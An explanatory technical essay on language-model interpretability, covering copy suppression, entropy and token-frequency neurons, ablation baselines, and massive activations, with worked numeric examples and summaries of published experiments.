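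The behaviour also shows up in ordinary web text. Half of L10H7's loss-reducing effect came from the 5% of predictions on which it helped most. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, the model had been predicting a word from the context, and the head attended to that word and suppressed it.

To find out how much of the head's work this explains, they deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared the model's output probabilities with the original ones, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The share explained is

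1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output probabilities, including changes that make predictions worse. It accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% of the absolute change in loss on each token, so it explains the head's average benefit much better than the head's effect on individual predictions.

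Unlike the erasing heads in GELU-4L, L10H7 affects the loss mostly directly. Its output lowers a token's logit through the unembedding, without passing through later components. Up to half of its smaller indirect effect comes from preventing a second suppressing head, L11H10, from suppressing the same token again.

Yet L10H7's suppression is useful only because other components predict copied words too strongly. A direct effect shows that a component's benefit doesn't depend on later components, but not whether it depends on the errors of earlier ones. We could therefore describe L10H7 as housekeeping, since it corrects what other components write, and still measure a clear direct contribution to the loss.

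It is not yet known why training produces this division of labour. One theory is that early heads learn the crude rule that words tend to recur, and suppressing heads then learn the exceptions. Another is that GPT-2 is too likely to predict the current token again because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. This can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall's group also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

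### Harm on a narrow task and benefit on average

Researchers first noticed heads like L10H7 because they seemed to make the model's predictions worse. The best-known case is the indirect-object task, in which the model must name the right one of two people. In one prompt, John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the right next word is "John". Three heads copy that name to the output, and L10H7 and L11H10 make it less likely, though not by enough to change the top prediction. An analyst who saw only these prompts would conclude that the two heads raise the loss.

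The prompts cause this impression, because the right answer is always a word from the context. In ordinary text, a word that the model wants to copy is often wrong. Suppose the model gives a copied token probability p, and the token turns out to be right a fraction q of the time. The slope of the average loss with respect to the token's logit is

p − q

so lowering the logit reduces the loss whenever the model is overconfident, with p greater than q. On the indirect-object prompts q is 1, and suppression can only hurt.

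For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, and the model gives the copied one a probability of 0.8, but that token is correct 60% of the time. A suppressing head lowers the probability to 0.6.

| Cases | Loss before suppression | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied token right (60%) | 0.223 | 0.511 | +0.288 |
| Copied token wrong (40%) | 1.609 | 0.916 | −0.693 |
| Average | 0.778 | 0.673 | −0.105 |

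The head makes the prediction worse in most cases and never changes the top-ranked token, but it lowers the average loss by 0.105 nats. On a dataset containing only cases from the first row, it would raise the loss.

L10H7 behaves much like this in practice. McDougall's group found that its direct effect raised the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowered it. Nearly all heads in the last three layers showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, and most of them raised the loss on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, raised the loss on most tokens even though their direct effect lowered it on average. How often a component helps is therefore a poor guide to its contribution to the loss.

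A narrow dataset can also make suppression look more sophisticated than it is. Some researchers have studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, and identified heads that favour the true answer. Campregher's *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* presents evidence that these heads suppress copying in general. Strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. Such a head appears to favour the truth because the prompts contain falsehoods, and it would look harmful if they contained the right answer.

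### Testing whether a component pays only through others

To show that a housekeeping component helps only through certain others, we have to measure its contribution with those beneficiaries in place and again without them. Let L be the loss of the full network, L(−E) the loss with the erasure blocked, L(−B) the loss with the beneficiaries removed, and L(−E, −B) the loss with both changes. Then:

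contribution with beneficiaries = L(−E) − L

contribution without beneficiaries = L(−E, −B) − L(−B)

If the first is positive and the second is zero, as with the eraser in the earlier worked example (5 and 0), the benefit depends entirely on the beneficiaries. If the second is also positive, the erasure also helps in some other way.

Most of what this requires already exists for GELU-4L. Janiak's intervention hides L0H2's output from the heads that would cancel it, which blocks the erasure without disabling the heads' other functions. Ablating all six heads would be a much worse test, because the rise in loss would also include the loss of those other functions. Comparing the loss on training text with and without the intervention would give the first contribution.

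If the loss rose, the next step would be to measure the leftover vector's direct and indirect effects separately, as Gould and colleagues did for successor heads. Only an indirect effect would support the idea that the erasure frees capacity. Even then, the cause might be normalisation, since a leftover vector lengthens the residual stream vector. Repeating the run with the normalisation divisors frozen would distinguish a normalisation effect from interference in a particular direction.

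To find which later components benefit from the erasure, we could do further runs with the erasure blocked, restoring later components to their original outputs one at a time to see which restorations bring the loss back down. We would remove those components when measuring the second contribution. It probably wouldn't be exactly zero, because removing useful components makes the network less confident, which changes how a given change in the logits affects the loss. A drop of nine tenths in the contribution would still be strong evidence.

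We should also remove L0H2 and the erasure together to find out whether the pair leaves the loss unchanged, as the writer and eraser do in the worked example, or is part of a circuit that lowers it.

To test copy suppression, McDougall's group ablated the three heads that copy the name in the indirect-object task. L10H7 and L11H10 then suppressed the name less, as expected if their suppression depends on the copying. That experiment measured logits on prompts where suppression does harm. To test the benefit, we would have to ablate copying heads on ordinary text and measure how much of L10H7's contribution to the average loss remains.

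## Lowering cross-entropy without changing the top prediction

A component can lower cross-entropy without correcting a single prediction, because cross-entropy depends on how much probability the model gives the right token, while accuracy depends only on which token it ranks first. Copy suppression can do this by lowering the logits of particular tokens. Some neurons do little to promote one token over another but change the model's confidence in its whole prediction, an effect that a researcher would miss by checking only the top token.

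### Why accuracy and loss come apart

Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens, and the one it ranks first is right 90% of the time. If it always gives that token a probability p, its average loss is

loss = −0.9 · log p − 0.1 · log(1 − p)

| Confidence in the top token (p) | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.692 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 |
| 0.95 | 0.346 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.80 | 0.362 |
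| 0.60 | 0.551 |

The top token and the accuracy are the same in every row. Yet at a confidence of 0.999, the model's loss is about as high as the 0.693 nats it would get by giving each token a probability of one half. The loss is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy. A model whose probabilities match the observed frequencies in this way is called calibrated.

As with copy suppression, lowering the confidence in the top token from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the loss in most cases but reduces it on average. The loss rises by 0.095 nats when the top token is right and falls by 2.303 nats when it is wrong.

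At a confidence of 0.99, the top token's logit is 4.60 higher than the other token's, and at 0.90 it is 2.20 higher. Dividing both logits by about 2.1 therefore produces the whole improvement. Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes their order, however large the vocabulary. If a factor *a* multiplies all the logits, the slope of the loss at one position is

∂L/∂a = (average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities) − (logit of the right token)

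When this slope is positive on average over the data, the model is overconfident, and shrinking all the logits together lowers the loss.

### How entropy neurons work

Entropy neurons shrink the logits in roughly this way. The entropy of a forecast, −Σ p log p, is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Researchers had noticed some odd neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2, with long output vectors that barely affected the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons change the entropy:

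- The neuron fires and adds a long vector to the residual stream.
- The vector points in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores, so it adds almost nothing to any logit.
- The stream is now longer, so the final LayerNorm has a larger divisor σ.
- LayerNorm divides the whole stream by σ, including the parts that encode the prediction.
- All the logits shrink by about the same factor, and the probabilities flatten.

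Stolfo's group found the ignored directions by singular value decomposition, which splits the stream into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the unembedding amplifies each. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and its amplification drops to nearly zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions. The group calls these directions an effective null space, and the six entropy neurons it selected write almost entirely into them.

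The amount of shrinkage follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the stream has length r and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length h, then, leaving aside LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, the logits shrink by the factor

r / √(r² + h²)

If h is half as long as r, the factor is 0.894. In the two-token example, this would lower the confidence from 0.99 to 0.984 and the loss from 0.470 to 0.427 nats.

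Surprisingly, a model short of space leaves some directions almost unread. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training had applied dropout (randomly setting some values to zero) to the residual stream. The unembedding's weakest directions were even weaker in the version with dropout. So the unread directions may be partly a by-product of dropout, rather than something training produced to control confidence.

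### Measuring the effect through LayerNorm

Only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after the last MLP layer, so the group could separate an entropy neuron's two routes to the output cleanly. They replaced the neuron's activation n with its average n̄. If x is the final stream and w is the neuron's output vector, the altered stream is

x′ = x + (n̄ − n) · w

Let L(x, σ) be the loss when LayerNorm uses the divisor σ, and let σ(x) be the divisor that x would normally produce. The group defined

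total effect = average of |L(x, σ(x)) − L(x′, σ(x′))|

direct effect = average of |L(x, σ(x)) − L(x′, σ(x))|

The direct effect is computed with the divisor fixed at its original value, as in direct logit attribution. The fraction 1 − (direct effect / total effect) then measures how much of the neuron's influence depends on the change in the divisor.

Stolfo's group compared the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons. They differed greatly for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total.

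LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. In LLaMA2 7B, the group also ablated last-layer neurons across 4,000 tokens and found a set whose ablation changed the entropy but rarely the top prediction.

### Hedging in repeated text

To find out when an entropy neuron fires, Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 in layer 11 (11.2378). Whenever its activation rose above its average, they reset it to the average. This slightly lowered the loss on tokens the model already predicted well and raised it on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" to follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the resulting spike in loss. The researchers call this behavior hedging, and they found the same pattern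 in the strongest entropy neuron of LLaMA2 7B.

Neuron 11.2378 has its largest measured effect in repeated text. When a passage occurs twice, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and copy the token that came next, which makes the model very confident. The group wrote 100-token passages twice in a row and, during the second occurrence, reset the neuron to its average activation from the first. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary web text containing a repeated six-token sequence, it fell by up to 20%.

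The 70% figure isn't evidence of a benefit, because the duplicated passages never depart from the original. Wherever the model already ranks the right token first, flattening the probabilities can only raise the loss. If the hedging lowers the loss, it does so in natural text, where a repetition can break off. After "Mr. Smith", for example, the next "Mr." may introduce someone else. Another entropy neuron, 11.2870, fires mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition, when that risk is greatest. Some entropy neurons have the opposite effect. Resetting 11.584 or 11.2123 in the duplicated passages slightly raised the entropy.

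Induction heads help to activate the hedging neuron, 11.2378. Its average activation during repetition was about 9, but fell to about 4 when the researchers switched off the main induction head by forcing it to attend only to the first token. The activation stayed at about 8 when they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, which carries no information about the particular token to copy. The neuron therefore seems to respond to a general signal that repetition is under way. This signal probably reaches the neuron through other components, because the head's direct contribution to the activation of most entropy neurons was small or had the wrong sign.

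An induction head therefore has two opposing effects on the model's confidence, which partly cancel. It raises the copied token's logit, and it helps activate neurons that shrink all the logits.

### Token frequency neurons

A model can also lower its confidence by moving towards the frequencies of tokens in its training data, which are a sensible guess when the context gives little information. Stolfo's group found that Pythia 410M's forecasts tend to be closer to these frequencies when their entropy is higher. They also identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If f is a token's frequency and c is the strength of the push, the neuron changes the probability to

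new probability ∝ old probability · fᶜ

Suppose one token is 5,000 times as common as another. A push of c = −0.1 then multiplies the rare token's odds relative to the common one by 2.3. This can change which token ranks first, whereas dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot. Token frequency neurons also write directly to the logits, so their main effect doesn't depend on LayerNorm's divisor.

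To measure how much of a neuron's effect runs along the frequency direction, the group ablated the neuron and then restored the logits along that direction only. With l for the original logits, l′ for the ablated ones and v for the log frequencies minus their mean, the adjusted logits are

l′ + [(l·v − l′·v) / ‖v‖²] · v

For five selected neurons in Pythia 410M, this restoration removed a large part of the change in loss. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, it removed about 60% of the effect for some neurons.

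When neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M fires, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet it brings the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. Whether such a neuron lowers the model's confidence depends on the text. On correct predictions in ordinary text, it lowers confidence and raises the loss. In duplicated passages, it has the reverse effect. Ablating it there raised the entropy, increased the loss on tokens the model had predicted well, and reduced the loss on tokens it had predicted badly.

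Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced the frequency information to a single direction in the unembedding's input space. They fitted a vector d so that multiplying it by the unembedding gives approximately the log frequencies. They then split the final state, after normalisation, into λ · d and a perpendicular remainder, which gives

probability ∝ f^λ · (evidence from the context)

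At λ = 1 the token frequencies count in full, at 0 they have no effect, and below 0 the model penalises common tokens. The researchers found the direction in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. λ fell as a passage went on and jumped back up where they spliced in an unrelated article. It stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, so the fall depends on how informative the context is, not on its length.

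Liu's group argues that any component controls this reliance on frequencies exactly to the extent that it writes along d. If so, token frequency neurons are one instance of a more general mechanism. Entropy neurons seem to be an exception, because the group measures λ after the final normalisation. A neuron that enlarges the divisor therefore shrinks λ along with everything else, even if it writes nothing along d.

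Changing λ can correct wrong answers. The group weakened the frequency component to 0.65 times its natural strength in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved 87.7% of 1,536 school mathematics problems without the change. This removed a net 14.3% of the remaining errors. In one problem, the original model gave the comma, a common token, more probability than "invited", then left the party's host out of its count. Weakening the frequency component made "invited" the top prediction, and the model answered correctly. All nine models in a wider test improved at their best setting, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. The Llama result doesn't mean that the frequency component raises the training loss, since mathematics problems are a narrow sample of text and the model had received further training after learning to predict ordinary text.

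### Absolute and net changes in loss

Stolfo et al. report the average absolute change in loss for both types of neuron, so each change counts as positive whether the neuron helped or hurt on that token. These averages measure how much a neuron influences loss, but not its net contribution, in which helpful and harmful changes offset each other.

The two-token example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a neuron lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.90:

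| How often the top token is right | Average absolute change in loss | Net change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | −0.14 |
| 99% | 0.12 | +0.07 |

The absolute change is positive in both rows, but the neuron helps only in the first. It stops helping when accuracy exceeds about 96%, because the small increases in loss on correct predictions then outweigh the large decreases on wrong ones.

Stolfo and colleagues conclude that these neurons improve performance by calibrating the model's output. Their token-by-token results show whether the loss rises or falls on each token. These results fit the conclusion, since lowering the model's confidence greatly reduces the loss when it is confidently wrong. But Stolfo and colleagues don't report how the increases and decreases balance over ordinary text, so the experiments don't show whether the neurons reduce the average loss.

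### What three neurons are worth in GPT-2 Medium

Baroni and colleagues come closest to reporting a net result. They took the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which they call confidence neurons, and replaced each one's activation with its average on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They write that ablating any of the three raised the loss, which would mean that each has a positive contribution. However, they plot the "absolute change" in loss and liken the measurement to Stolfo's total effect, so they may not have kept the sign.

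Ablating all three neurons together reduced the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. A calibrated model would show the same pattern, so this does not show that the neurons adjust confidence for almost no benefit. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small error in confidence barely raises it, while the entropy changes in proportion to the error. In the two-token example, raising the confidence from its ideal value of 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the entropy by 6.9% and raises the loss by only 0.18%. GPT-2 Medium was already fairly well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.02.

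A 0.1% change is also not small for three neurons. GPT-2 Medium's loss on this text is 2.54 nats, so the change is about 0.0025 nats. The model beats uniform guessing by about 8.3 nats and has 98,304 MLP neurons, or about 0.00008 nats per neuron. If the loss rose, these three neurons average about ten times that. The comparison is rough, because separate contributions don't add up to the total gain, but the three would be far from the least useful neurons in the network.

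Baroni's group also studied the neurons in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out for their long output vectors and even effect on the logits, but ablating them no longer changed the loss or the entropy. Without a divisor that depends on the residual stream, they could not rescale the logits. This is strong evidence for the mechanism. The neurons in these models are also loss-neutral under removal, to within the precision of the experiment. Their large weights don't show that they are useful there, because the fine-tuning lasted only 500 steps, and weight decay could shrink a weight by at most 0.3% in that time.

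Removing LayerNorm from the three larger sizes of GPT-2 raised the loss by between 0.014 and 0.025 nats on web text like the fine-tuning data, less than the 0.07 nats in GPT-2 Small. Longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate the increase. This gives a rough upper limit on how much the loss depends on anything LayerNorm does that the rest of the network can't learn to replace, including its part in confidence control. The limit doesn't apply to the neurons' contribution to the original network, because other components could compensate during fine-tuning. Removing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model irreparably.

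The neurons seem to explain little of even this small gap in loss. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy fell to that of the version without LayerNorm, but the gap in loss on that text shrank only from about 0.064 nats to about 0.06. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy was about 12% lower in the version without LayerNorm (2.53) than in the original (2.86), while ablating the three neurons lowered it by only 3%. Some of this overconfidence must therefore have other causes, possibly including the fine-tuning itself.

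Removing LayerNorm also raised average loss much more on unfamiliar text. On The Pile, a more varied collection, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.44 to 130.2 nats, although the median barely changed. The increase came from three samples containing tokens, such as tabs, that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The loss on some individual tokens exceeded a million nats. LayerNorm prevents errors of this size by limiting the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding. This benefit comes from the normalisation as a whole, not from the entropy neurons in particular.

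It is also unclear whether the GPT-2 Medium result holds for larger models. Baroni's group describes GPT-2 XL as an exception, where ablating the top three neurons changed confidence in the opposite direction. However, the group's account of that direction conflicts with its results for GPT-2 Medium.

### Confidence neurons in newer models

Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean but still divides by a number that grows with the stream's length, so the same mechanism can work in them too. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism in open models that answer questions from a supplied text. In three models, ablating the 30 strongest entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer changed almost nothing. Ablating the five strongest induction heads reduced the entropy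 neurons' activity, which extends the earlier finding on repeated text to a more realistic task.

On questions the models had answered correctly, ablating the induction heads also raised both the loss and the entropy. The heads therefore increased confidence overall, even though they activated neurons that reduce it. Because these neurons reduce confidence, an answer correctly copied from the text can look uncertain, which is a problem for developers, who often use entropy to detect made-up answers. Kuleshova and colleagues didn't measure how ablating the entropy neurons affects the loss, so their results show that the neurons control confidence in these models, but not that this control lowers the loss.

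Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, a 2025 comparison of base and post-trained models, identified the ten strongest candidate entropy neurons in each model's last MLP layer. The two lists largely overlapped, and the shared neurons had similar weight norms and effects on the logits. A change in the neurons' output weights is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but post-training could still have changed how strongly the neurons activate.

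Entropy neurons may also influence which answer a model gives. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that when the context contradicts a fact the model has learned, ablating entropy neurons makes the model copy some answers from the context instead of using its stored knowledge. If a model always outputs its top token, rescaling the logits alone can't cause this switch, so the neurons must also favour some tokens over others. This is plausible because much of their effect in Pythia and Gemma doesn't depend on the divisor.

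## Zero, mean and resample ablation

To remove a component from a running network, a researcher has to replace its output with another value, because later components still read the residual stream. The earlier worked example replaced the eraser's output with zero to get its contribution of 5, whereas the experiments on entropy neurons used each neuron's average activation. The choice of replacement can change a measured contribution severalfold, and it can make an essential component look loss-neutral.

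### Four substitutes

Let c(x) be the component's output on input x, and let L(x, v) be the loss on x when the value v replaces that output and later components respond. The loss contribution is the average of L(x, v) minus the average of L(x, c(x)), and the common baselines differ only in v:

| Baseline | Substitute v | What the contribution measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The rise in loss if the component wrote nothing |
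| Mean | The average of c over a dataset | The rise if it wrote its average output on every input |
| Resample | c(x′), where x′ is a random other input | The rise if its output came from unrelated text |
| Optimal | The constant a* that minimises the average of L(x, a) | The rise that no constant output could avoid |

Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They call all four methods total ablations because the substitute carries no information about the current input. Adding random noise to the output is only a partial ablation, since some of the original signal survives. Substituting the output from a prompt that shares most of its words with the original is also partial, for the same reason.

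Among total ablations, the optimal constant a* always gives the lowest contribution. The average loss for a random substitute is an average over many constants, none of which gives a lower loss than a*. There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

A substitute value can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information that later components need, while spoofing adds false information, so that later components treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Suppose a classifier sees two equally common inputs with different labels, and one component tells them apart. If that information is deleted, the classifier's lowest possible average loss is 0.693 nats, which it gets by giving each label a probability of 0.5. If the component instead takes its value from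 the other input, the classifier may give the wrong label a probability of 1, which makes the loss infinite.

In most networks, a zero doesn't signal missing information, so zero ablation can spoof too. Dropout training changes this, because later components learn to treat a zero as missing information. But it also tends to spread each computation over many components, so a researcher who retrains a network with dropout is measuring a different network from the original.

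### The eraser under each baseline

In the earlier example, the writer's x has mean 2 and variance 1, the eraser normally adds −x, and the loss is the squared error. If v replaces the eraser's output, the error is x + v, which gives:

- Zero: the average of x² is 2² + 1 = 5.
- Mean: the eraser's average output is −2, and the average of (x − 2)² is the variance, 1.
- Resample: the average of (x − x′)² is the sum of two variances, 1 + 1 = 2.
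- Optimal: for a constant a, the average of (x + a)² is (2 + a)² + 1, which is lowest at a = −2, where it is 1.

The unaltered network has a loss of zero, so these are also the loss contributions. They are easiest to check when x is 1 or 3 with equal probability, which has the right mean and variance:

| Baseline | Error when x = 1 | Error when x = 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 3 | 5 |
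| Mean | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 or −2 | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| Optimal | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Under mean ablation, the eraser still subtracts 2 from every input, so most of the erasure still happens. The estimate includes only the part of the eraser's effect that varies with the input. If x were always exactly 2, the eraser's contribution would be 4 under zero ablation and 0 under mean or optimal ablation, although the network would depend on it just as much.

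Whether the constant part should count depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what the eraser computes from its input can leave out the constant part, because a fixed bias of −2 could supply it. But this network has no such bias, so the constant part has to be included when the question is whether the network would have a higher loss without the eraser.

Mean ablation has the same problem with entropy neurons. A neuron held at its average activation still increases the residual stream's norm by its average output, which shrinks the logits. The changes in loss that Stolfo's and Baroni's groups measured therefore don't include any benefit from a constant reduction in confidence.

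Resampling has the opposite fault. The eraser subtracts a value that belongs to another text, which leaves the true x in place and adds an error. Half of the resampling estimate of 2 comes from losing the right value and half from subtracting a wrong one. With squared loss and linear later computation, resampling gives exactly twice the mean-ablation estimate. Li and Janson show that the mean is also the optimal constant under those conditions.

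A constant factor of two would not affect the relative importance of a component's different functions. Gould and colleagues found that mean ablation and resampling gave similar shares for each behaviour of their successor head, and took this as a sign that the baseline matters little there. But a component's loss contribution is a total, which could still differ between the two methods even when the shares are similar.

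Resampling can also create damage when a researcher removes two components at once. Under zero ablation, the writer and eraser both add nothing, and the loss is zero. If their resampled outputs come from the same other text, the writer adds x′, the eraser subtracts x′, and the loss is still zero. If the outputs come from two different texts, x′ and x″ don't cancel and the loss is 2. A pair that is loss-neutral under every other baseline would then appear to reduce the loss.

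### How far the estimates differ in GPT-2 Small

Li and Janson compared the baselines on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using the indirect-object task. They measured harm as the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's.

| Baseline | Average harm per component | Optimal estimate as a share of this one, median component |
|---|---|---|
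| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component of GPT-2 Small, the optimal-ablation estimate was a third of the mean-ablation estimate and less than a fifth of the resample-ablation estimate. Based on the eraser example, we would expect it to equal the mean-ablation estimate and be half the resample-ablation estimate. Later computation in a transformer is far from linear, so the mean can be a poor substitute for a missing value. The gap is even larger for average harm, where the optimal figure is only 6% to 9% of the others.

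Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, since the optimal constant conveys no more information about the input and does less damage. As a check, they compared each baseline with a substitute taken from a prompt that has the same wording but different names. This substitute disturbs the network less, and they consider it the best of the older methods where suitable prompts exist. Its ranking of the components correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with the rankings from mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation.

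Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing, because a component that always sends a strong and exact signal may have no neutral value. The tuned constant might also switch on a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use for the task. The main limitation for housekeeping components is that optimal ablation, like mean ablation, gives a score of zero to a component whose only useful contribution is constant. A clearly positive score is therefore good evidence that the component's response to its input matters, but the network may still need a component that scores zero.

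When the researchers ablated with zero or an optimal constant, they made one important exception and left the outputs at the padding token before each prompt unchanged. They regarded this position as part of the network's structure, because its outputs are the same for every prompt and attention heads may read from it when no other token is relevant.

### Massive activations

A few extreme values in the residual stream show how much can depend on a constant. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an entry of the stream as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model, at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries for a short sentence qualified. They always occupied the same two dimensions, at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

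The group replaced these entries once, at the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the network. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
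| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

In LLaMA2-13B, setting two numbers to zero raised the loss from 1.59 to 8.65 nats. The infinite value for the smaller model comes from limited numerical precision, because in exact arithmetic softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. Fixing the numbers at their means raised the smaller model's loss by only about 0.001 and 0.002 nats on two other collections of text.

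The contrast arises because the values are nearly constant, so mean ablation leaves nearly all of each one in place. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 across 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. Its squared mean is about 330 times its variance, compared with 4 times in the eraser example. A researcher who relied on mean ablation would conclude that these values are loss-neutral.

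Sun and colleagues also set an equal number of ordinary activations to zero, which did no harm. This is a weak control, because the ordinary values were close to the median of about 0.2 and so hardly changed. The comparison with the mean is more informative because it shows that the model needs these entries to be large but doesn't need them to carry information about the text.

### What massive activations and attention sinks do

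According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the values emerge abruptly within one layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes the MLP that produces them as an amplifier. In certain dimensions, its output grows with the square of the input's component along one direction, so only the few tokens aligned with that direction receive huge values. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry of that MLP's input controls whether the values appear, triggering them when it passes a threshold. Each model has its own fixed position for this entry.

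Normalisation then makes all but the few huge entries negligible, which leaves almost the same vector in every text and at every middle layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes these vectors as implicit parameters, because later layers can use them like fixed weights.

Attention heads use this constant vector as an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention whatever its meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. If it puts 90% of its attention on the sink, the other tokens contribute a tenth of what they otherwise would to its output, and the sink adds a nearly fixed vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that sinks adjust the strength of heads' outputs in this way and bias some heads towards nearby words.

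Massive activations and sinks appear in an order that fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations come two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. But the link between the two varies by model design. In Llama-style models, the sink depends on a few dimensions that an experimenter can intercept, while models with LayerNorm produce it elsewhere. Clamping the three largest dimensions raised the loss in all three models, but the test used only eight sequences.

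These values also have drawbacks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that they make the model's internal vectors less varied and constrain later attention. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some values in Google's Gemma 3 models exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and produced infinities during use and fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues trained models whose attention had explicit, learnable biases, and these models didn't develop massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that design changes can suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making language modelling worse. For example, rearranging the normalisation steps removes the massive activations but keeps the sinks.

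This doesn't contradict the collapse under zero ablation. A loss contribution describes one trained network, and the seven nats measure how much that network's later layers have come to depend on the constant. A network that had never learned to use massive activations seems to do very little worse.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these substitutes on one scale. They studied how four open chat models judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

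Let a be such a neuron's activation on the statement in the prompt and a′ its activation on the partner. Write m for the midpoint between them and Δ for the difference a′ − a. Replacing the activation with v then amounts to a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it takes the midpoint value and no longer distinguishes the two statements. At λ = −1 it takes its value for the partner statement.

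The eraser's contributions all fit on one curve if we treat x = 1 and x = 3 as partners. The eraser then outputs −1 or −3, the midpoint is −2, and the loss for either input is

loss = (1 − λ)²

Mean ablation gives both inputs a dose of 0 and a loss of 1. Resampling gives a dose of +1 or −1 at random, with losses of 0 and 4, which average 2. Zero ablation gives a dose of +2 when x is 1 and −2 when x is 3, with losses of 1 and 9, which average 5. The eraser responds to the dose in the same way in all three cases, and the estimates differ only because the baselines produce different doses.

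Ahmad and colleagues found the same lack of control in the language models:

- Zero ablation removes the distinction only if the midpoint happens to be zero, which is rare for specialised neurons.
- Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 on balanced data, but individual doses reached 5.1 in size.
- Resampling from balanced data works like a coin flip between no change and a full swap. The variance of the dose was between 1.35 and 2.48.

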